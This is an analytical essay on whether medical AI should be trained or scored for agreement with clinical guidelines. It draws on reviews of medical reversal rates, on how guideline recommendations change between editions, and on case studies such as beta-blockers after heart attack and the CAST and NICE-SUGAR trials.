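# Guideline-concordance as a target for medical AI, given how often medical practices are reversed

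## What guideline-concordance means and how it becomes a target for medical AI

Clinical practice guidelines are documents in which a panel of clinicians, usually convened by a medical society or a public health body, advises other clinicians on how to test for and treat a condition. Guideline-concordance means agreement between a recommendation or treatment and the current guideline. Hospitals have long audited doctors on it, and developers of medical artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted it as a target, training systems to achieve it or scoring them against it. Guidelines change, though, and randomized trials sometimes show that a recommended treatment does nothing for patients or harms them. A system that always matches the guideline will recommend those treatments too. Whether developers should aim for concordance depends on how often guidelines recommend such treatments and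 on how good the alternatives to concordance are.

### A heart attack in 2025

Beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure, have been standard treatment after a heart attack for decades. In February 2025, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) published *Guideline for the Management of Patients With Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2025). It recommended starting an oral beta-blocker within 24 hours in patients with no contraindication, to reduce the risk of a second heart attack and of dangerous heart rhythms. The recommendation received the top grades for strength (Class 1) and evidence (Level A). If a doctor had asked an AI system that spring about a patient whose heart still pumped normally, advice to start the drug would have scored as concordant and advice to leave it out as an error.

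*Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues, 2025) pooled patient-level data from five randomized trials. The 17,801 patients had recently had a heart attack and had no other reason to take a beta-blocker. Their ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, was at least 50%, which is considered normal. Over a median of 3.6 years, 8.1% of those assigned a beta-blocker and 8.3% of those assigned no beta-blocker died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure. The hazard ratio was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07), where 1 means no difference. *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (Jernberg, 2026) concluded that the guidelines should change for these patients, though Jernberg is not a neutral party, having worked on one of the five trials and on the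 pooled analysis.

The case is not clear-cut, because Rao and colleagues graded the start of treatment in the first day, whereas the trials tested whether patients should stay on the drug for years. The 2025 guideline's supporting text describes the best duration as unclear for patients whose hearts pump normally. In *Are Beta-Blockers Always Beneficial After a Myocardial Infarction?*, the American Academy of Family Physicians pointed out that a separate American guideline, on chronic coronary disease, had already stopped recommending routine use beyond the first year. The drug does seem to help patients whose hearts are slightly weakened. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a review from November 2026, cites a pooled analysis of 1,885 patients with ejection fractions of 40% to 49%, in whom death, heart attack or heart failure occurred at a rate of 3.26 per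 100 patient-years with a beta-blocker and 4.30 without.

So a careful reader of the guidelines in 2025 could have found the doubt, but a scoring program that stores only the graded recommendation, "Class 1, Level A, start a beta-blocker", has no record of it.

### How a panel arrives at a graded recommendation

The work starts with a literature search, which for the 2025 guideline ran from July 2023 to April 2024 and concentrated on randomized trials, though the committee also considered registries, cohort studies and expert opinion. For questions of the highest clinical importance, the two societies can commission a separate evidence review committee to do a formal systematic review. The writing committee then drafts and votes. The 2025 committee included cardiologists, surgeons, emergency physicians, nurses, pharmacists and patient representatives, and members with industry ties relevant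 to a section could not vote on it. Peer reviewers read the draft, the governing bodies approved it in October and November 2024, and the guideline was published ten months after the literature search ended.

Panels give each recommendation two grades. Strength of recommendation is how firmly the panel recommends an action, and certainty of evidence is how much confidence the underlying studies justify. The GRADE working group, which maintains the most widely known grading system, uses "quality" and "certainty" of evidence interchangeably in its handbook. Panels grade strength and certainty separately because strong evidence can show a small benefit, and an urgent treatment can be the obvious choice even without good trials. Rao and colleagues' guideline has examples of both. ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, have Level A evidence but only a Class 2a recommendation ("reasonable")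 in lower-risk patients. In a meta-analysis of 98,496 people with heart attacks, 7.1% of those on the drugs died within 30 days, compared with 7.6% on placebo. Immediate catheterization for patients with unstable circulation has a Class 1 recommendation even though the data are limited because trials had mostly excluded such patients.

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence and the strength of a recommendation separately, but links the two. Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a panel makes a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. The panel weighs benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and what patients value, with costs, feasibility and equity as secondary considerations. When certainty is low, the recommendation should be conditional in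 all but special circumstances.

Panels often break this rule. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) reviewed 12 ACC/AHA guidelines and 69 from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*. Of the 715 strong recommendations in the ACC/AHA guidelines, 232, about a third, rested on low-quality evidence and only 81 on high-quality evidence. GRADE allows strong recommendations on low-quality evidence in five situations, such as when a toxic drug might save a patient from a fatal fungal infection. Yao and colleagues judged that 26 of the 232 fit one of these situations, as did 40 of the 122 strong recommendations on low-quality evidence in the ASCO guidelines.

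They call the remainder "inappropriate", but that does not necessarily mean wrong. One of their examples is the advice to calculate a patient's individual risk before heart-valve surgery, which few surgeons would dispute. The remainder's lean toward intervention is more worrying. Where ACC/AHA panels had relied on expert opinion, 113 of their 115 strong recommendations on low-quality evidence favoured doing something over not doing it. An AI system that learns to agree with such recommendations will learn the same lean.

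Expert consensus is the agreed judgment of a group of clinicians. Panels rely on it where trials are missing, and AI developers use it to score answers where no guideline exists. *Striving for High‐Quality Clinical Guidelines*, a May 2026 editorial in *United European Gastroenterology Journal*, urged guideline authors to move away from consensus, which it described as subjective and prone to bias. Yao and colleagues argue instead that every panel has to interpret evidence and reach agreement, so treating "consensus based" guidelines as a separate kind mostly lets panels relax the link between the evidence and the strength of their recommendations.

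### Reversal, replacement and the measures that tell them apart

A medical reversal occurs when a randomized trial shows that an established practice, meaning a test or treatment already in common use, is no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. The lesser standard can be no treatment at all, as in the beta-blocker trials.

Most change in medicine happens because a better treatment comes along, rather than through reversal. For example, clot-dissolving drugs save lives after a major heart attack, but trials later showed that opening the artery mechanically works better still. Rao and colleagues therefore prefer the mechanical route but keep the drugs for patients who cannot reach a suitable hospital within 120 minutes. An AI system that still recommends a replaced treatment gives second-best advice, while one that still recommends a reversed treatment exposes patients to side effects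 and cost for no benefit. A retained recommendation is one that a panel carries into the next edition of a guideline without weakening, reversing or dropping it. Retention is weaker evidence of correctness than it sounds, since a panel can retain a recommendation simply because nobody has run a trial to test it.

Whether a study can detect a reversal depends on what its authors measure.

- A process measure is a record of whether recommended care was given, as opposed to how the patient fared: for instance, the share of heart-attack patients who leave hospital with a beta-blocker prescription.
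- A patient outcome is what happens to the patient, such as death, symptoms, function or complications; the pooled beta-blocker analysis counted deaths, heart attacks and heart failure.
- A surrogate outcome is a laboratory value or other marker that researchers use in place of a patient outcome: inclisiran cuts LDL cholesterol by about half, and Rao and colleagues recommend it as an option although its clinical outcome trials have not reported.
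- Confounding by indication is distortion that arises because sicker or different patients receive different treatments: doctors withhold beta-blockers from patients close to circulatory shock, so in hospital records the people who took the drug would live longer even if it did nothing.

Concordance is a process measure, and guideline bodies invite its use as one. According to a table on interpreting recommendation grades in Guideline Central's *IDSA GUIDELINES Bundle*, a collection from the Infectious Diseases Society of America, adherence to a strong recommendation could serve as a quality criterion or performance indicator. The table describes conditional recommendations as ones where different choices will suit different patients, which leaves little for a concordance score to measure.

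### Four ways into an AI system

The beta-blocker recommendation could reach a medical AI by several routes, and they differ in how easily anyone can correct it afterwards.

The oldest way guideline-concordance becomes a target is through training labels. Developers collect descriptions of patients, label each one with the treatment that a guideline recommends or a group of clinicians would choose, and train the model to reproduce it. Every heart-attack case then has "beta-blocker" as part of the right answer. To undo this after a reversal, the developers have to find the affected cases, relabel them and retrain the model.

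With language models, guideline-concordance can also become a target less visibly, through rubrics. Clinicians write a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and a second model marks answers against it. The marks can serve as a test score or as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. A cardiologist who wrote such a checklist in the spring of 2025 would reasonably have included the beta-blocker. If the rubric doesn't mention the guideline, nothing in it will show that the item is out of date once the guideline is revised.

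Other systems look up documents when a question arrives and compose the answer from them. NICE-RAG, for example, draws on a database of 300 guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. Much decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice or alerts during care, could work this way. An operator can correct such a system in an afternoon by replacing one document with another. But the operator has to wait for the guideline panel to write the new document, or decide alone that the old one is no longer correct.

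Finally, guideline-concordance can become a target through the test that a regulator or hospital applies before it approves or buys a system. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, built an automated test from 32,155 guideline recommendations and describe measuring adherence as a prerequisite for judging whether a model is ready for real-world use. If buyers adopted such a test, a developer who updated a model on the November 2025 analysis would lose a mark that a competitor who hadn't updated would keep, until the test's makers revised it. Tan and colleagues record the strength and evidence level of each recommendation, so a buyer could give the weaker ones less weight.

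### Why developers choose it

The most obvious good reason to score medical AI against guidelines is that it saves expert labor. Tan and colleagues point out that new models and new guidelines appear every year, and that having experts check every model against every recommendation is not feasible. A program can check answers against a written recommendation instead. The recommendation is also available from the start, whereas the beta-blocker trials needed years of follow-up. And anyone who disagrees with a score can look up the recommendation, read the trials behind it and dispute the score.

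The strongest reason to make guideline-concordance a target is statistical: guidelines summarize trials with far more patients than a single hospital could learn from. In the ACE inhibitor result, mortality was 7.1% with the drug and 7.6% without it. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. A hospital that treats 500 heart attacks a year would have to randomize every one of those patients for about 170 years. A model trained only on that hospital's records would have no realistic chance of finding the benefit, while a model that follows the guideline can use the result without having to rediscover it.

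Concordance is not the same as good care, as guideline writers acknowledge. Rao and colleagues' preamble describes guidelines as meeting the needs of patients "in most, but not all, circumstances". Even if every recommendation were right, a perfect concordance score would therefore raise a slight suspicion that some patients who needed different care did not receive it.

### The candidate targets

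Developers could aim for any of five targets. The table applies each to a patient in mid-2025 with a recent heart attack, a normal ejection fraction and no other reason to take a beta-blocker.

| Target | What earns a good score | Advice it would have favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Current guideline text | Agreement with the recommendation in force | Start the beta-blocker |
| Guideline text weighted by certainty of evidence | The same, with more credit where the evidence is better | Start the beta-blocker, at full credit |
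| Expert consensus | Agreement with a group of clinicians | Depends on who is in the group |
| Recorded patient outcomes | Advice that went with better results in past patients | Probably the beta-blocker, unless developers correct for who received it |
| Randomized trials of the AI itself | Better outcomes when clinicians have the system than when they do not | No answer for several years |

Weighting recommendations by the certainty of their evidence might help with the 232 strong recommendations that Yao and colleagues traced to low-quality evidence, but it would not have helped with the beta-blocker recommendation. That recommendation carried Level A, based on large and fairly consistent trials, most of which predate the routine reopening of blocked arteries. The rest of the treatment around the drug then changed, and a high evidence grade did not protect the recommendation against that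 change.

Recorded outcomes appeal to people who think guidelines are too blunt. In the commentary *The Algorithmic Paradox*, Husain (2025) contrasts guidelines, which are based on studies of populations, with AI systems that use patterns in large datasets to make predictions for individuals. Husain writes that the two often diverge but offers no data on which is right when they do. The main reason to be careful with recorded outcomes is confounding by indication. Records show what happened to patients whom doctors chose to treat, but only some of the doctors' reasons for choosing them.

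A randomized trial of the AI avoids that problem because chance decides which clinicians or patients get the system. But it is slow and imprecise. The pooled beta-blocker analysis studied one drug in 17,801 patients and still could not exclude a benefit of up to 13%. A trial of an AI adviser would combine hundreds of such decisions, so a good overall result could hide several bad recommendations. The result would also strictly apply only to the version of the software tested.

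## Reviews of randomized trials: how often established practices fail when tested

If established practices almost never failed when tested, developers could aim for guideline-concordance and accept an occasional mistake like the beta-blocker. The usually quoted failure rate of 40% comes from a review of one journal and is easy to misread.

### Ten years of the New England Journal of Medicine

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested a practice already in use. Among the 363, 146 (40.2%) reversed the practice, finding it no better than a lesser or earlier alternative, and 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it. The other 79 (21.8%) were inconclusive, according to the paper's press release, *Researchers Identify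 146 Contemporary Medical Practices Offering No Net Benefits* (3BL Media, 2013).

Not all of the 146 meet the usual definition of a medical reversal, which requires a randomized trial. According to the blog Science-Based Medicine, which went through the full paper, randomized trials made up 68% of the 1,344 articles and 76% of the reversals, so about 35 reversals rest on weaker designs. Some of the 146 also concern precautions rather than treatments. For example, doctors had worried that certain vaccines might trigger relapses in people with multiple sclerosis, and two studies found no increase in risk.

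### Fifteen years of three journals

Several of the same researchers later did a larger review, limited to randomized trials. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017, continuing from where the earlier review stopped. The work took about 7,000 person-hours.

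The researchers started with 7,036 original articles, of which 3,017 reported randomized trials of a medical practice. They set aside 1,373 trials of novel practices, meaning ones that doctors used only within research, which left 1,644 trials of established practices. Of these, 1,229 had positive or inconclusive results and 415 had negative results. The researchers called the 415 "tentative" reversals and looked for a systematic review, which pools all the trials on a question, to check each one. Reviews contradicted 19, so the final count was 396.

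The paper reports its 396 reversals as 13% of all 3,017 randomized trials. That is correct, but nearly half of those trials tested novel practices and could not have produced a reversal. Most readers will want the rate among the 1,644 trials that could have, which is about 24%.

Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals (53%) and were inconclusive for 109 (28%). The researchers found no review for the remaining 78 (20%). Counting only the confirmed reversals gives a failure rate of 209 out of 1,644, or about 13%.

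The gap between the two reviews' reversal rates, 40% and 24%, might reflect which practices the readers counted as established as much as how often such practices fail. The reviews covered different journals and years, and they also sorted studies differently. Prasad and colleagues classed 27% of their articles as tests of established practice, while Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed 54% of their trials that way. As a share of everything examined, reversals were slightly more common in Herrera-Perez and colleagues' later review (13%) than in Prasad and colleagues' (11%).

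### Specialty journals and primary care

Established practices seem to be reversed less often in cancer medicine than in medicine in general. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, applied similar methods to three oncology journals and found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices. They estimated that the reversed practices had been in use for a median of 9 years before the trial that reversed them, and the longest for 50. The reversal rate for gut and liver diseases seems closer to that of medicine in general. *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* reports 52 reversals among 212 tests.

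| Review | Journals | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | *New England Journal*, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | JAMA and *Lancet*, 2003–2017; *New England Journal*, 2011–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | Three oncology journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |
| *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* | Six specialty journals, 2015–2019 | 212 | 52 | 25% |

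Vinay Prasad worked on at least three of these reviews, so they are not independent checks on how to define an established practice.

*Evidence reversals in primary care research* (Ruchon, Grad and colleagues, 2021), often cited as a more comforting result, measured how often later evidence reversed trial findings, not how often established practices failed when tested. The study covered 408 randomized trials from the early 2000s that a service for family doctors had selected as valid and relevant to patients. It compared each trial's finding with the 2019 information on the same topic in DynaMed, a reference work for clinicians. Later evidence had reversed 35 of the findings (9%) and had not reversed 359 (88%), while 14 (3%) were unclear.

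Ruchon and colleagues studied whether a good trial's finding lasts, while the reviews in the table covered whether a practice already in use holds up in a trial. Many practices in use had never had a good trial. Their 9% is therefore not a substitute for the reviews' figures, although Steven Novella, a neurologist writing at Science-Based Medicine, called it a more reasonable figure for reversals. The 9% also combines 18 cases in which a treatment that had looked effective later didn't with 17 in which a treatment that had looked useless turned out to work. One of the 17 was dexamethasone, a steroid, for sore throats. A 2003 trial in 184 children found no important effect, but six years later a pooled analysis of eight trials found that steroids brought pain relief about six hours sooner. The 88% includes topics on which nobody had published anything new.

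Still, the primary care study suggests that it is much safer for a medical AI to copy recommendations based on carefully selected trials that measured patient outcomes than recommendations based on habit.

### From tested practices to all of medicine

None of these percentages measures how much of medicine is wrong. Prasad blurred this point in the 2013 press release, saying that "a large proportion of current medical practice, 40%," had been found to offer no benefits. By 2021, the headline of *The fallacy of using observational study to guide medical treatment*, a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, stated that about 40% of medical procedures and drugs aren't useful. The opposite error is also possible. Haslam and colleagues note that their 64 reversals were only 4% of all the cancer trials they examined, and infer that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them. But two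 thirds of those trials tested novel practices, and the calculation leaves out practices that nobody has tested.

The overall failure rate of medical practices depends heavily on the untested ones. As a made-up example, suppose that medicine consists of 1,000 practices and that researchers have tested 200 of them, of which 80 (40%) failed.

- If all 800 untested practices are sound, 80 of the 1,000 are useless, which is 8%.
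- If the untested practices fail at the same rate as the tested ones, another 320 are useless, and the total is 400, or 40%.

The overall failure rate is 8% plus 0.8 times the failure rate among untested practices, so if a tenth of the untested practices fail, the overall rate is 16%. Using the 24% from Herrera-Perez and colleagues instead of 40%, the two scenarios give about 5% and 24%. The trials can't narrow the range further because they don't measure the failure rate among untested practices.

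Untested practices may be better than tested ones. Nobody runs a trial of insulin for type 1 diabetes or of setting a broken leg, because the benefit is too obvious and withholding the treatment would be cruel. But a practice can also go untested because nobody will pay for the trial. Only 9% of the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found came from trials funded solely by industry, although industry funded between 35% and 49% of registered trials over much of the same period. A company has little reason to test a product that already sells. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* adds that most recommendations in that specialty rest on low-quality evidence and that researchers may seldom test them rigorously. It gives this as one explanation for why guidelines reverse their recommendations much less often than 40% of the time. The overall rate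 at which practices fail could therefore be higher or lower than 40%, depending on whether untested practices are worse or better than tested ones.

Even a correct percentage of practices that fail when tested would not be the percentage of an AI system's advice that is wrong, because these reviews count each treatment once, whether doctors give it to a million people a year or a few hundred.

### Objections to the counts

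Novella points out that researchers mostly test practices they already doubt, and the 2013 figures fit this rather well. If trials tested only practices that were as likely to fail as to hold up, about half of the clear results should be reversals, and 146 out of 284 were. This is a good reason not to apply the 40% to medicine as a whole. It is a weaker defense of the practices themselves, since doctors were using them on patients while researchers doubted them.

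Prominent journals may also prefer surprising results, which would inflate the reversal rate. Science-Based Medicine raised this possibility about the 2013 review because 77% of articles on new practices found them beneficial, compared with 38% of articles on established ones. Editors might find "new drug works" and "standard treatment fails" more exciting than "standard treatment still works". On the other hand, Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of negative trials are never published, which would hide reversals. The specialty journals don't settle the question, because the rate in gastroenterology was close to that of the general journals and the rate in oncology was half of it. I would read the table much the same way if the true figure for tested practices were 15% or 30%, but it can't give developers a precise number.

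A practice found to be "no better" in a trial isn't necessarily harmful, and may even be useful. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a trial as negative if the practice missed its main goal, or if it failed to show a statistically significant advantage on an outcome such as death or quality of life. They also required the more expensive of two established treatments to show a benefit, so some "reversed" practices may work as well as the cheaper option. One of their examples is yearly mammography for women in their forties. In a trial of 160,921 women, those offered screening had a relative risk of dying from breast cancer of 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 1.04. That result is compatible with both no effect and a reduction of a third. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening every two years from age 40, so an AI system that treated this reversal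 as settled would now contradict a major guideline.

Other entries do involve harm. Stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots occurred in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, while adverse events occurred in 5% and 1%, respectively. It is hard to tell how often harm occurs across medicine, because researchers often don't look for it. Howick, Koletsi and Ioannidis (2022), in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, found statistically significant evidence of harm for 127 interventions, which was 8.1% of all those they studied but 22% of the 577 for which researchers had measured harms.

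A single trial can mislead, as the dexamethasone example shows. The systematic reviews are the best check on this. Among the tentative reversals on which they reached a clear conclusion, they confirmed 209 and refuted 19. These confirmations are weaker evidence than independent studies would be, because a review had to include the trial in question to count as confirmation, and a large trial can dominate the pooled result. The researchers also did not appraise the quality of the trials or the reviews, a weakness that the referees raised in the letter published with Herrera-Perez and colleagues' paper. The list also counts trials rather than practices, and two of the 20 reversals that the paper describes in detail concern the same operation, coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart.

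The most important objection for guideline-concordance is that an established practice need not be a guideline recommendation. When referees asked whether the definition was too permissive, the researchers replied that they had accepted any practice that appeared in guidelines or that they could show was in use outside trials. They conceded that this use might range from occasional to nearly universal. Seven of the 20 detailed entries name a guideline or official body that had recommended or supported the practice. Others, such as the entry on wearable fitness trackers for weight loss, cite only common use. The reversal rate is therefore more directly relevant to expert consensus as a target than to guideline-concordance, because clinicians asked for their judgment will tend to endorse what they and their colleagues do. It is still a reason for caution about guidelines, but it does not give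 the exact rate at which their recommendations are reversed.

### Four reversals

#### Drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would prevent some of these deaths, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them very effectively. Investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomized those whose extra beats were suppressed to continue or switch to placebo. In the 1991 report, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Prasad and Cifu, in *The reversal of cardiology practices*, cite CAST as a trial that found no survival benefit, which understates the harm.

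#### Hormone therapy to prevent chronic disease

Heart disease becomes more common in women after menopause, when estrogen levels fall. Estrogen pills improve cholesterol, and in observational studies women who took hormones had far fewer heart attacks than those who did not. By the 1990s hormone therapy was among the most prescribed medications.

The Women's Health Initiative randomized 16,608 women to estrogen plus progestin or to placebo, and stopped that part of the study in 2002 after an average of 5.2 years. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63), so the treatment seemed to raise the risk it was supposed to lower. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were about 7 more coronary events, 8 more strokes and 8 more invasive breast cancers, but 5 fewer hip fractures. Earlier studies had suggested that hormones protected the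 heart, most likely because women who chose them were healthier and better off to begin with. The reversal applies to preventing chronic disease. Hormones do relieve hot flashes and other symptoms of menopause, and doctors still prescribe them for that purpose.

#### Intensive glucose control in intensive care

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, and those with the highest levels are more likely to die. In 2001 a randomized trial of 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium, found that using insulin to keep blood sugar in the normal range cut deaths in the unit from 8.0% to 4.6%. Professional societies then recommended tight blood sugar control for intensive care patients generally.

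NICE-SUGAR, a trial of 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals published in 2009, compared a blood sugar target of 81 to 108 milligrams per deciliter with a target of 180 or less. Within 90 days, 27.5% of patients under intensive control had died, against 24.9% under the looser target, or about one extra death for every 38 patients treated intensively. Blood sugar fell dangerously low in 6.8% of the intensive group and 0.5% of the other group. A randomized trial had supported the original recommendation for intensive control, but that trial enrolled surgical patients at a single hospital, whose feeding practices other hospitals did not share.

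#### Stents for stable angina

Stable angina is chest pain during exertion, caused by a narrowed coronary artery. A cardiologist can see the narrowing on an X-ray, open it with a stent (a small mesh tube) and see the blood flow improve. Stents therefore seemed likely to prevent heart attacks and deaths. But many heart attacks begin when a fatty deposit ruptures in a part of the artery that wasn't severely narrowed, where no one would have put a stent.

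The COURAGE trial (2007) randomized 2,287 patients to stents plus medication or to medication alone. Over a median of 4.6 years, 19.0% of the stent group and 18.5% of the medication group died or had a heart attack. Some cardiologists objected that the patients' disease had been too mild. ISCHEMIA (2020) then enrolled 5,179 patients whose tests showed moderate or severe restriction of blood flow, and compared early catheterization, followed by stents or bypass surgery where suitable, with medication first. In the invasive group 145 patients died, compared with 144 in the medication-first group. Patients with frequent angina got more relief from the invasive approach, so a guideline can reasonably recommend stents to relieve symptoms. But an AI system would be wrong to recommend them to prolong life in these patients, because the trials found no survival benefit.

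### Why reasonable treatments failed

John Ioannidis explained to Ipaktchian (2012) that many of the established practices that don't work were adopted long ago on little or no evidence. The four cases are more instructive than this explanation suggests, because each practice had a respectable argument behind it.

Three of the four practices relied on a surrogate outcome. The drugs in CAST reduced extra beats, insulin normalized blood sugar and stents widened arteries. Doctors could see these improvements, but they turned out not to track survival. An AI system trained to improve such measures would have learned to favor the same treatments faster than doctors did.

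Confounding in observational studies was the main source of the error about hormone therapy. Similarly confounded studies in the 1990s helped revive bypass surgery on a beating heart by associating it with better early results. Both treatments would have looked beneficial in hospital records from that decade. But when a trial followed 2,203 randomized patients for five years, those who had the beating-heart operation were more likely to have died (relative risk 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.58).

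All four had a plausible physiological rationale. Such a rationale makes weak evidence seem stronger, and it usually leaves out the treatment's other effects. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats but could also provoke lethal rhythms, and insulin lowered blood sugar but sometimes too far.

Developers could use these patterns to flag recommendations that rest on surrogate outcomes, observational studies or a single small trial. This would have flagged all four of these practices but not beta-blockers, which were tested in large trials that measured deaths, before the rest of treatment changed. Ruchon and colleagues similarly describe how, as fewer people smoked and cardiovascular risk fell, the bleeding caused by aspirin came to outweigh its benefit for people who have never had a heart attack or stroke. Flags would also catch plenty of good advice. For example, doctors lowered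 blood pressure and LDL cholesterol partly because these measurements predicted heart attacks and strokes, and large trials later showed that the treatments prevented both.

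## Studies of successive guideline editions: how long recommendations last

The reviews of trials count practices, many of which never appeared in a guideline. Comparing one edition of a guideline with the next shows more directly which recommendations the panel kept.

### Eleven heart guidelines and their successors

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared older and newer editions of 11 ACC/AHA guidelines, which were published between 1998 and 2007 and revised between 2006 and 2013. The topics included heart failure, pacemakers and the assessment of heart patients before non-cardiac surgery (*Durability of cardiology guideline recommendations varied over time*, Healio, 2014). The researchers listed every recommendation of the strongest class, Class I (now written "Class 1"), in the older editions, and four reviewers looked for each of these 619 recommendations in the newer ones.

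Panels retained 495 of the 619 recommendations (80.0%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and omitted 67 (10.8%). *Study examines variation in cardiology practice guidelines over time* (Medical Xpress, 2014) splits the 9.2% into 8.9% downgraded and 0.3% reversed, which amounts to two reversals. Panels fairly often became less sure of their advice, but they almost never told doctors to stop doing what the previous edition had recommended.

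Recommendations lasted longer when the evidence was better. Where the older edition gave a level of evidence, panels retained 90.5% of recommendations supported by multiple randomized trials, 81.0% of those supported by one trial or observational data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion. After adjustment for differences between guidelines, the odds of a downgrade, reversal or omission were 3.14 times as high for opinion as for multiple trials, and 3.49 times as high for one trial or observational data. Both estimates are imprecise, so the study doesn't show that recommendations supported by a single trial last longer than those based on opinion.

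Even among recommendations backed by multiple trials, panels downgraded or reversed 3.8% and dropped 5.7%, according to NEJM Journal Watch (consistent with 4 and 6 recommendations out of 105). A commentary from the American College of Cardiology called the study "brilliant if somewhat obvious", because a panel is unlikely to abandon a recommendation with several trials behind it until several more contradict it. The 90.5% retention rate therefore partly reflects how much new evidence a panel needs before it changes a recommendation.

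Retention also varied between guidelines, from 15.4% to 94.1%. The lowest figure has a 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 45.4%, which matches 2 retained recommendations out of 13, so it probably reflects one short guideline rather than a whole field.

Adding the 9.2% and the 10.8% does not show that a fifth of the strongest recommendations were wrong, because an omission means only that the reviewers found no matching item in the newer edition. The panel might have merged the recommendation with another, moved it to a different guideline, thought it too obvious to print or lost confidence in it. *Class 1 lesson* (Cardiovascular Business) quotes Neuman and colleagues as saying that each possible reason has different implications for practice, and that guideline bodies should explain what they remove. Without an explanation, a developer who compares the two editions can't tell whether an AI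 system should keep giving the advice.

*Trials-Based Cardiac Best Practices Stand Test of Time* (Health Data Management) reports that the researchers' supplementary analyses suggested downgrades seldom followed new studies, and that many may have come from experts reading the old studies differently. The 9.2% is therefore best read as the rate at which panels changed their minds. Judged by the newer editions, an AI system that had learned the older ones perfectly would have been too confident or wrong on that share of the strongest recommendations. Another 10.8% had no counterpart in the newer editions against which to judge the system.

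### Eleven reversals in gastroenterology

Gastroenterology panels seem to reverse their recommendations far less often. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* covered 20 societies from 1990 to 2019 and counted 11 reversals in the 129 guidelines that had an earlier edition for comparison.

The definition of a reversal explains much of the difference. A change counted only if the newer edition recommended against something that the older one had recommended, without putting another test or treatment in its place. If a panel softened its advice, dropped it without comment or switched to a better drug, the change did not count.

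The 8.5% for gastroenterology (11 reversals in 129 guidelines) is also a rate per guideline, while the 9.2% for cardiology is per recommendation, so the two can't be compared directly. Cardiology panels downgraded or reversed 57 Class I recommendations in 11 guidelines, or about five per guideline. Counting only the two outright reversals lowers the cardiology rate to 0.18 per guideline, compared with 0.09 in gastroenterology. With so few reversals in cardiology, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

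Not all of the 11 gastroenterology reversals involved failed treatments. A 2005 guideline from the American liver society listed morbid obesity as a contraindication to liver transplant, and the 2013 edition relaxed this to a relative contraindication. But unlike the downgrades in cardiology, the gastroenterology reversals usually followed new evidence. Panels cited new evidence for 10 of the 11, including randomized trials for seven.

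Two of the reversals concern pentoxifylline, a drug for severe alcoholic hepatitis. In 2010 the American College of Gastroenterology suggested considering it, based on one placebo-controlled trial in which fewer treated patients died. The college withdrew the suggestion in 2018, citing nine trials in which the drug did not improve short-term survival. The European liver association reversed its recommendation the same year.

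### How few recommendations rest on strong evidence

Neuman and colleagues' findings matter more because few recommendations have several good trials behind them. According to *Few AAP Guidelines Based on Strong Evidence* (Cincinnati Children's, 2025), only 10.6% of the 236 recommendations in the American Academy of Pediatrics' current guidelines had Level A evidence, meaning well-conducted trials or meta-analyses, although panels had rated 34.7% of them as strong.

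In *Levels of Evidence Supporting Recommendations in Gastroenterology*, Saito, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that high-certainty evidence supported 13% of the 2,609 American guideline statements that used the GRADE system. Panels made 52% of the statements strong recommendations, and more than a third of those rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. The share of statements with high-certainty evidence fell over time as societies published more of them.

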